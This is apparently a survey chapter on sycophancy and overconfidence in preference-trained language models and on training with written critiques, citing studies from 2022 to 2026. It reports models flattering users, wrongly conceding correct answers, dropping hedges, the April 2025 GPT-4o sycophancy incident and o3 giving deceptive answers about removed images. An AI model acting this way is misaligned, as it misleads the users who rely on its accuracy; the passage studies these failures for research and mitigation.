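Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

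To test whether human comparisons encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public comparison dataset. GPT-4 labeled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices, with the others held constant. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest influences, but raters also favored truthfulness.

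Those two preferences conflict when the user is wrong, so Sharma and colleagues tested that case with 266 misconceptions. For each, they produced a sycophantic answer by sampling 4,096 candidates and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

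Human raters also generally preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's mistaken belief, so flattery is unlikely to explain their errors. They could not look anything up and probably could not tell which answer was true, which is the problem of a low $c$ again.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. In one test, Sharma and colleagues measured how often an assistant went along with a user who credited a poem to the wrong poet. The assistant did so less often when they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, but more often during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

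In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) find a weaker link between human preferences and sycophancy. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They had a model grade how agreeable the answers were in three comparison datasets and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset that samples raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

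The averages hide some large differences. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only play the part of the user. Data from live users may therefore need more correction than data from hired raters. A reward model can learn to favor agreement in general even from a dataset full of warranted agreement.

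Preference training can also encourage inappropriate agreement when a model replaces the human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using an automated judge whose grading instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony. The trained model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than under matching instructions that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen values increased the rate in some cases and decreased it in others.

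Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models on HH-RLHF and tested them on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% relative to the starting models, and it fell with both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Most of the drop came from the supervised stage, in which the models imitated the raters' preferred answers, rather than from training on the comparisons. Preference training had improved InstructGPT's truthfulness on the same benchmark, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on the data and model. After training, the small models also agreed with stereotypes about groups of people more than twice as often, and Li and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is the reason.

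### Losing the signs of doubt

Preference training can also worsen a model's calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. One likely cause is that training concentrates probability on a few answers. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these match how often each is correct. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 0.4 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy gives that answer a probability of almost 99%, even though it is still correct only 60% of the time.

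Users usually can't see the probabilities, so they rely on wording instead. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the origin of overconfident wording in four comparison datasets, including those from WebGPT and OpenAI's summarization work. Raters did not favor phrases such as "I'm certain", but in direct comparisons they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. If that means a split of roughly 45 to 55, raters in the opening example would need to catch only about 9% of errors, not 29%, to choose the true answer half the time. This bias is much milder than the example assumed, but crowdworkers who notice a tenth of the errors would barely exceed even the lower threshold.

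A reward model trained on these datasets showed a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues used it to score only the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings named no city, so accuracy could not have affected the scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The training data contained full answers rather than fragments like these, which may explain some of the exaggeration.

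People rely more on a model's answers when it doesn't hedge. In a trivia game, 25 participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty. When the model hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that has learned to drop its hedges will therefore sound certain to most readers.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar bias toward high confidence scores. The researchers gave reward models two copies of the same answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that the dataset marked as worse.

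They propose two corrections. The first retrains the reward model to like high confidence on preferred answers ($y_w$) and low confidence on rejected ones ($y_l$), with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_w,\text{high})-r_\phi(y_w,\text{low})\big)+\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(y_l,\text{low})-r_\phi(y_l,\text{high})\big)\Big]$$

The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

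$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(k - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $k$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For an answer that scores 1 below average, the adjustments are reversed.

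Leng and colleagues measured the results by expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On a set of common-sense questions that Llama 3 8B answered directly, the score adjustment cut the error to 0.05, from 0.17 with ordinary PPO, while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Their evidence that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse is mixed, because the same model, answering directly, had a lower error after PPO than before it on four of six test sets.

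Both corrections use raters' preferences or the reward model's scores as a proxy for truth. If a convincing falsehood scores above average, the adjusted reward encourages the model to state it with more confidence. The corrections are useful where the reward model already scores accuracy well. Elsewhere, developers need rewards based on the correct answer, including rewards for abstaining when the model does not know it.

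### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory involved feedback from live users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released in ChatGPT on 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

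The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, called this signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. Users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels when they read it, which may be long before they find out whether the advice was good.

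OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers were told to judge tone and style but were not explicitly told to look for sycophancy. Some thought the model seemed slightly "off". Users rated the new model well in A/B tests, which give different users different versions, and these ratings persuaded the company to launch it. The A/B tests had the same weakness as the training signal, because both measured immediate approval.

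OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paid users. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop in real traffic is good evidence that sycophancy can be reduced.

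*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why sycophancy can survive changes to the reward. It models an agent whose possible beliefs about its feedback are all somewhat wrong. The agent adopts whichever belief best fits the feedback on its past behavior, then acts on that belief. An agent that cannot distinguish approval from accuracy takes the approval it gets for flattering users as evidence that it is accurate, so it keeps flattering them. In this theory, the agent is honest only within certain ranges of reward. Outside them, it settles into sycophancy or alternates between sycophancy and honesty, so raising the reward for honesty does not improve its behavior gradually.

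Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape the agent's beliefs as well as its rewards. The experiments described here give more support to fixing the reward first. Accuracy improved in Wen and colleagues' study once the reward tracked correctness, and GPT-5's sycophancy fell when OpenAI penalized it. The theory still helps explain why more thumbs-up data from an already sycophantic model is unlikely to reveal the fault.

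### Signs of the problem

The clearest warning sign is that raters approve more of the model's answers after training even though its accuracy hasn't improved. A developer can check for this by having raters judge the model's responses to questions with known answers, before and after training. The most informative questions are those both versions get wrong. If raters approve many more of these wrong answers after training, the model has become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

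Before training, a developer can also estimate what share of errors raters catch by planting known errors in some of the comparisons. Planting them in both confident and hedged answers helps, since raters may catch far fewer in confident prose. To check the reward model, the developer can score the same answer with "I'm certain" and with "I think" in front of it. If the confident version scores higher even when the answer is wrong, training is likely to make the policy overconfident. Stated confidence that clusters near the maximum on both easy and hard questions is a warning sign in the policy itself.

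The simplest test for sycophancy is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a wrong answer that the user claims to believe. To catch unsupported claims, the developer can remove information that the model needs. OpenAI asked its models about images it had removed from the prompt. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning model.

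Testers' unease also deserves attention when evaluation results look good. Before the GPT-4o launch, it was one of the few signs of a problem.

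## Turning written critiques into corrected answers

Unlike a comparison, a written critique names the problem, so someone else can check the objection.

First, a person finds a claim that is false or that the source does not support. They explain what is wrong, point to evidence and write an instruction for fixing it. A person or a model then revises the answer as instructed, and the developer fine-tunes the policy to give the corrected answer to the original prompt. The correction should change as little as possible, because the policy learns to imitate everything in the corrected answer. If the editor removes an invented date and also makes the prose more formal, the policy learns to write more formally too.

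### DeFacto

Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, built a dataset called DeFacto in this way. They took articles from XSum, a collection of BBC news stories with one-sentence summaries, and generated new summaries with PEGASUS, a leading summarization model at the time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then followed six steps for each summary:

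1. Decide whether the article supports everything in the summary.
2. If it doesn't, classify the errors as intrinsic (the summary distorts something in the article) or extrinsic (the summary adds something that isn't there).
3. Explain why the summary is or is not consistent with the article.
4. Select a sentence from the article as evidence.
5. Write an instruction for correcting the summary, using a template such as "remove", "add" or "replace".
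6. Edit the summary, making only the necessary changes.

One article concerned a BBC nature program in which snakes chase an iguana. In the summary PEGASUS generated, the BBC had strongly refuted claims that it faked the scene in *Planet Earth II*. The worker explained that *Planet Earth II* does not appear in the article, and selected the sentence with the BBC's denial as evidence. The instruction was "Remove the information about Planet Earth II from the summary", and the edited summary left out the title but was otherwise unchanged.

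The scene did come from *Planet Earth II*, so this correction deletes a true statement. The edit is right for factual consistency, but it would not make the summary more factual. Whoever writes the instructions for critics has to decide whether critics should enforce factual consistency or factuality.

The workers annotated 2,561 summaries and found errors in 71.1% of them. Extrinsic errors appeared in 58.8% of the summaries and intrinsic errors in 22.0%, and some contained both. Workers mostly fixed extrinsic errors by removing information and intrinsic errors by replacing it.

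To measure agreement, Liu and colleagues had two more workers annotate 100 of the summaries. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.56 on whether a summary had an extrinsic error but only 0.19 on whether it had an intrinsic one. Spotting an extrinsic error, such as a name the article never mentions, is fairly mechanical, whereas spotting an intrinsic error requires judging whether a paraphrase distorts the article. Most summaries had only one annotator, so the intrinsic labels are unreliable.

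These workers had passed a qualification test that most applicants failed. They earned $1.20 to $2.00 per summary at a target rate of $12 an hour, which implies six to ten minutes for a single sentence. That cost makes it hard to collect this kind of data in bulk.

The edits were still a better training target than XSum's own summaries. Liu and colleagues scored both, along with PEGASUS's summaries, using DAE, an automatic measure of whether the article supports the relations between words in a summary. XSum's summaries averaged 0.62, PEGASUS's 0.69 and the workers' edits 0.90. A model that imitates XSum's summaries therefore learns to add unsupported details.

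### How much the critique helps an editor

Liu's team next fine-tuned models to edit flawed summaries, varying the input the models received. The table gives results for the largest model, T0pp, which has 11 billion parameters. The last column shows the word overlap between the model's edit and the human edit, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Editor's input | DAE | Overlap with human edit |
|---|---|---|
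| None (original summary) | 0.704 | 76.0 |
| Article and summary | 0.835 | 77.0 |
| Summary and instruction | 0.857 | 87.5 |
| Article, summary and explanation | 0.899 | 81.8 |
| Article, summary and instruction | 0.904 | 88.7 |
| Article, summary, instruction and explanation | 0.911 | 89.2 |
| None (human edit) | 0.905 | 100 |

An editor with no critique closed about two-thirds of the gap between the original summaries and the human edits, and adding the critique closed the rest. The best editor's summaries scored slightly higher on DAE than the human edits it learned from, so differences of 0.01 near the top of the table probably mean nothing. Human judges compared 100 original summaries with versions edited using the article and instruction, and by majority vote found 97% of the edited versions more consistent.

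A critique also limits how much the editor changes. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 scored 0.892 on DAE when given only the article and summary, but its edits had an overlap of just 37 with the human edits. Adding an instruction raised the overlap to 72 and DAE to 0.910. Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 could produce a consistent summary, but it tended to write a new one instead of repairing the old one.

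In everyday use, nobody writes the critique, so Liu and colleagues trained a critic model to write the instruction and passed the result to the editor. This gave a DAE of 0.859, only slightly better than with no critique. Judges found 39% of the critic's instructions useful for correcting the errors and another 31% partly useful.

They also trained a single model to write the critique first and then the edited summary. Whether this beat editing alone depended on what the model had to write first:

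| Output | T0pp (11 billion) | T0-3B (3 billion) | T5-3B (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit only | 0.835 | 0.821 | 0.784 |
| Explanation, then edit | 0.867 | 0.838 | 0.796 |
| Instruction, then edit | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.804 |

Writing an explanation first helped all three models a little, but writing an instruction first lowered the scores of two of them. This may be because an explanation lets the model choose how to correct the answer, while a mistaken instruction commits it to a bad edit.

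In *Personalized Abstractive Summarization by Tri-agent Generation Pipeline*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a small model with 700 million parameters to write editing instructions and ChatGPT to carry them out. The DAE score, an automatic measure of consistency, rose from 0.699 to 0.772, and to 0.803 after reinforcement learning rewarded the small model for instructions that led to better edits. ChatGPT reached 0.884 with human instructions and 0.834 with its own. However, the edits from its own instructions had an overlap of only 57 with the human edits, compared with 75 for those from the small model's instructions. The DAE score alone would not show how much of the original text had been lost.

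### Fine-tuning on the corrections

If a separate model edits the summaries, the model that wrote them keeps making the same mistakes. Imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) instead trains the original model on corrected answers. A person writes a critique of the model's answer, and a model writes several revisions based on it. The developer keeps the revision that best incorporates the critique and fine-tunes the original model to produce it directly from the prompt.

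Sampling several revisions helps because models often ignore part of a critique. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reports that a randomly chosen revision addressed the critique's main point 50% of the time, and the best of five did so 57% of the time. Revisions written without the critique addressed the same point 31% of the time.

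To choose the best revision, the team asked a language model whether each one incorporated the critique. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_0$ for the original answer, $f$ for the critique and $y_i$ for a revision, the score is

$$R(y_i) = \frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y_0,f,y_i)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y_0,f,y_i)+P(\text{No}\mid x,y_0,f,y_i)}$$

They averaged this over five wordings of the question. In principle, training could use all the revisions and give more weight to those with higher scores:

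$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{R(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R(y_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor the top score. If two revisions score 0.8 and 0.7, the first gets 2.7 times as much weight when $\tau$ is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as much when $\tau$ is 0.01. The team took the limit as $\tau$ approaches zero, where only the best revision $y^*$ gets any weight. The loss is then $-\log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss.

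The first test, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), used only 100 critiques of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers wrote the critiques themselves, sampled 20 revisions for each, and kept the revision whose text embedding (a list of numbers that represents meaning) was closest to the critique's. After fine-tuning on the 100 results, GPT-3 wrote summaries that raters preferred to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, compared with 44% after fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 points.

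The 2023 project used 5,000 critiques from hired annotators. Raters preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3% of the time. That rate was lower than in the first test, partly because the annotators' summaries were much better than the Reddit users'. Fine-tuning directly on the human summaries gave 28.9%, and fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%. When the team also trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model, the rate rose to 50.8%.

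Neither project reported factual errors separately. Raters ranked the summaries by overall quality, and in the larger dataset 77% of the critiques concerned coverage (important information the summary left out), while only 16%, or about 800, concerned accuracy. Much of the gain may have come from adding detail, because the longest revision beat a randomly chosen one 65% of the time, while the language model's choice did so 56% of the time. A model trained to add detail can also learn to invent more of it. A developer who wants to use ILF against hallucination should ask for critiques of accuracy alone, then count unsupported claims before and after training.

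Annotators took an average of 183 seconds to write a critique, 62 seconds to make a comparison and 196 seconds to write a summary from scratch. For answers this short, critiquing the model's attempt saves almost no time over writing a good answer. Critiques should save more time on long answers with only one or two mistakes.

When a model answers from memory, it is safer to write a critique such as "Remove the birth date" than one that supplies the correct date, because the model may never have learned that date.

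### Keeping the wrong answer in the training data

ILF discards the original answer once someone has corrected it. Chain of Hindsight, the method in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023), puts both answers in the same training example. An example might contain a question, the word "Bad", a poor answer, the word "Good" and a better answer. The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels. Because it reads the poor answer before predicting the better one, it can learn how they differ. After training, the developer adds "Good" to the prompt to ask for a better answer.

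The feedback in these experiments came from templates that turned existing ratings into phrases such as "a worse summary", so no critique named a specific error. When raters compared summaries for accuracy relative to the source post, they found the Chain of Hindsight summary more accurate than one from an RLHF model in 38.7% of comparisons and less accurate in 31.8%, with ties in the rest. The advantage was larger for coherence and coverage. This is modest evidence that the format helps with factual consistency, but the experiments did not test whether detailed critiques would help more.

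A developer can also treat the original and corrected answers as an ordinary preference pair, as Yu and colleagues did for image descriptions in RLHF-V. The developer can then use the pair to train a reward model or to train the language model directly with DPO.

### Letting models write the critiques

OpenAI used GPT-4 instead of human critics to produce pairs of original and corrected answers, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4 answered a prompt, then listed any hallucinations it found in its answer. If it found any, it rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If that check found none, OpenAI kept both versions as a comparison for training the reward model. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times.

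OpenAI used this procedure to reduce answers that departed from a supplied text. To reduce false claims about the world, it used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as false, along with more human comparisons. With all these measures, GPT-4 scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, compared with 30% for an earlier version. TruthfulQA supplies no source text, so we can't infer much from the gain about whether the rewriting procedure worked.

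GPT-4 wrote, criticized, rewrote and approved the answers, so an error it could not recognize would go uncorrected. The rewrite was also always the preferred answer. If rewrites were usually shorter or more cautious, the reward model could learn to favor those qualities instead of accuracy.

Giving the critiques to people is safer, because they can reject the bad ones. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model on human critiques of summaries and had it write eight critiques of each new summary. Raters who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone, and took only slightly longer.

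To check whether the additional objections from assisted raters were valid, Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters. Help therefore made raters more thorough with almost no loss of precision. However, most of the extra critiques concerned missing content, and only a modest number concerned inaccuracies.

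Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries. Critiques improved the revisions only when the model wrote several and the researchers picked the one with the highest predicted helpfulness. Asking for several revisions without a critique and keeping the best one worked about as well, or better. An editor without a critique also did surprisingly well on DeFacto. Before paying for critiques, a developer should therefore measure how much answers improve when the model is simply asked to revise them.

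The models could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed without being able to identify the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close that gap. A critique that reports no errors is therefore weak evidence that the answer has none, and the same model may still rate the answer as flawed.

### Training a critic on planted errors

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, on code. Raters may miss the same errors a critic misses, so OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings and used it to train the critic with reinforcement learning. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably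 because raters agreed less about which critiques were good.

On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human contractors' 63% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each critique.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. OpenAI acknowledged that CriticGPT's suggestions "are not always correct". Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than those working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

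Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward-model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticized}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favors critiques that raise more objections. The team could not say which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would require separate data collection and training.

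They also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Other contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of that difference may be because reviewers accepted persuasive but false criticisms, and some because the critic had selected which answers they reviewed. Still, the result suggests that a first human check leaves many errors in the data.

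### Checking the critic

To check a critic, a developer needs a set of answers whose errors are already known. Precision is the share of the critic's objections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Compiling the list of errors is hard. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of DeFacto in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* and could use only 25% of its explanations as written. Many combined several errors, and others were vague or wrong. The researchers also verified further errors suggested by a language model, which increased the number of known errors by 31%. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto's workers had marked consistent, 128 contained errors. If the same rate holds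 for the rest of the dataset, the true share of flawed summaries is closer to 78% than 71%.

The researchers then asked four models to list every inconsistency in a summary. The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
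| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

For every 100 real errors, the best of these models found 67 and raised about 35 false objections. All four models date from 2024, so a developer should test a current model rather than assume it has the same error rates. Error rates also depend heavily on the prompt. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered without reasoning first, its precision rose to 0.78 but its recall fell to 0.26.

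Error rates like these limit what a loop such as GPT-4's can achieve. Suppose half of all rewrites contain one error, and the critic finds 67% of errors and never flags a correct rewrite. Then about a quarter of the rewrites it approves will still be wrong. Repeating the loop produces more approved rewrites but doesn't lower that share, because each new rewrite is just as likely to contain an error that the critic misses.

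The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source, like *Planet Earth II* in the iguana summary. When the researchers changed such details to false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of them. It seems to have accepted the original details because they matched its training data. A critic with this weakness would mostly remove false additions and leave true ones. That might be acceptable for a general assistant, but not for a summarizer that must report only what a contract or medical record contains. A test set for that use should include true statements that the source doesn't support.

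False objections were often about information the summary had left out, although the prompt asked only about claims the summary made. The models also objected to statements that the article implied but did not state. Revising an answer to address such objections can add unnecessary text or remove a sound inference.

The developer can favor recall when a person reviews every critique, since the reviewer can discard false objections. Precision matters more when critiques feed directly into training, because a false objection can turn a correct answer into a wrong one that is then labeled as better. In either case, the test set should include error-free answers, to measure how often the critic invents a problem. It should also include errors that models made naturally, since the bugs people planted for CriticGPT were more severe and harder to spot than ChatGPT's own.

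Even a critic that passes these tests may not improve the policy. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, but did not train a model to test this. They warned that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the labels.

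## Using written critiques in reinforcement learning

A comparison or a pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information. Suppose a model writes a biography of a little-known chemist with one false sentence, "She earned her doctorate in Vienna." Training on a fail mark makes the model less likely to produce the whole biography, including its true sentences. A written critique, such as "Her doctorate was from Prague, not Vienna," could identify the error and supply the correction.

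GRPO scores each answer against its group's average, so if every biography in a group contains an error and fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to write programs, in groups of four attempts per problem, and the model could learn nothing from 74% of the groups.

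Critiques can help correct some of these failures. In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that, after reinforcement learning, failed 29% of its training problems in all four attempts. On a retry, the model solved 7% of those problems when told that its solution was incorrect and 55% when given a step-by-step critique.

In theory, critiques can also shorten the search for a correct solution. If a solution has five steps with ten options each, a pass/fail reward may leave the model searching through 100,000 combinations. A critique that always identifies the first wrong step reduces the search to about 50 tries. Real critiques are less reliable than that. Users also rarely supply a critique, so the model has to learn to give better answers without one.

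### Retrying with the critique

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use a method called self-distillation. The model answers a prompt $x$ with $y_0$, receives a critique $f$, and writes a revised answer $y_1$. Training then makes $y_1$ more or less likely as a response to $x$ alone, using the update

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\big],\qquad A = R(x,y_1)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R\big(x,y_0^{(i)}\big)$$

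Here $R$ is the reward, $N$ is the number of first attempts, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes $y_1$ more likely. The weight $A$ is the revision's reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If two of eight first attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, a correct revision has a weight of +0.75 and an incorrect one has a weight of −0.25. Subtracting the average reward of the revisions instead would make every weight zero when all the revisions are correct, even though the critiques have worked best in that case.

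The model saw the critique when it wrote $y_1$, but the update leaves out a standard correction for this. The correction multiplies each answer's weight by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is 0.006, and a few answers with unusually high ratios can dominate training. Leaving out the correction introduces some bias, but training was more stable and gave better results without it.

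In the chemist's case, the model would read the critique and rewrite the biography with "Prague". If the new version passed the fact-check, training would make the model more likely to write that version when the user asks for the biography without giving a critique.

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with critiques from a much larger Qwen model. The table shows scores on first attempts, without a critique. The last column gives the scores for a second method, which trains the model to predict the critique.

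| Task | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path (puzzles) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| LitBench (story writing, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Rewarding both attempts was usually not enough. The model scored 35.2% on Knights and Knaves because it learned to use critiques without improving its first attempt. Self-distillation also did worse when a one-sentence verdict of correct or incorrect replaced the critique.

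The gains were largest where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. Gains are harder to achieve on a factuality test, because learning where one chemist studied doesn't help a model answer where another did. Only a general behavior, such as leaving out details the model has low confidence in, could carry over to new people.

In Critique-GRPO, the model retries only when all its first attempts fail. The method adds some of the retries to the original group, choosing correct ones where possible, and scores every response against the combined average. With eight failures and one correct retry, the retry gets +0.89 and each failure gets −0.11, so the group now provides a training signal. The method also gives extra weight to correct retries that the model would have been unlikely to write.

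Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% across eight mathematics and science benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42.7% for the best version of GRPO without critiques. With Qwen3-8B, the averages were 68.3% and 64.5%. About two-fifths of each gain remained when the critique contained only a statement that the solution was incorrect. Retrying and reweighting the answers produced that part of the gain, and the critique's details produced the rest.

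Another form of self-distillation, SDPO, doesn't need a revised answer. As *MulFeRL* (2026) describes it, one copy of the model reads the critique and another doesn't, and both assign probabilities to the tokens of the original answer. Training moves the probabilities from the copy without the critique toward those from the copy with it. If the copy without the critique gives "Vienna" a probability of 60% and the copy with it gives 2%, training strongly discourages that word. The two copies should largely agree on the true sentences, so training has little effect on those.

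In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that step-by-step critiques on reasoning problems mainly changed the tokens where the reasoning went wrong. The resulting model scored 16.1 percentage points higher than one trained with GRPO, and 5.3 points higher than one distilled from a copy of itself that saw a correct solution instead of a critique.

### Learning to write the critique

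Song and colleagues' second method gives the model an extra task, which is to predict the critique of its own answer. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(f\mid x,y_0)\big]$$

Training multiplies this loss by a constant and subtracts it from the usual reinforcement learning objective. The chemist's biography becomes part of the prompt, and the model learns to continue with the critique "Her doctorate was from Prague, not Vienna." This loss does not train the model to write the corrected biography.

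Training with written critiques can improve a model's first attempts because the same parameters produce both answers and critiques. If only 1% of attempts succeed, the model needs about 100 attempts to produce one success, but it can learn from a critique of every failure. This method beat self-distillation on puzzles and MATH500, but not on story writing. The trained model can also critique and revise its own answers, although the benefit leveled off after a few rounds.

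In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Their experiments used simulated airline and retail customer service, and a simulated online shop. A larger model reviewed each agent's steps, explained the mistakes and gave corrected actions. The researchers kept each wrong action in the training example, added a message marking it as wrong, and trained the agent to write the explanation and the corrected action.

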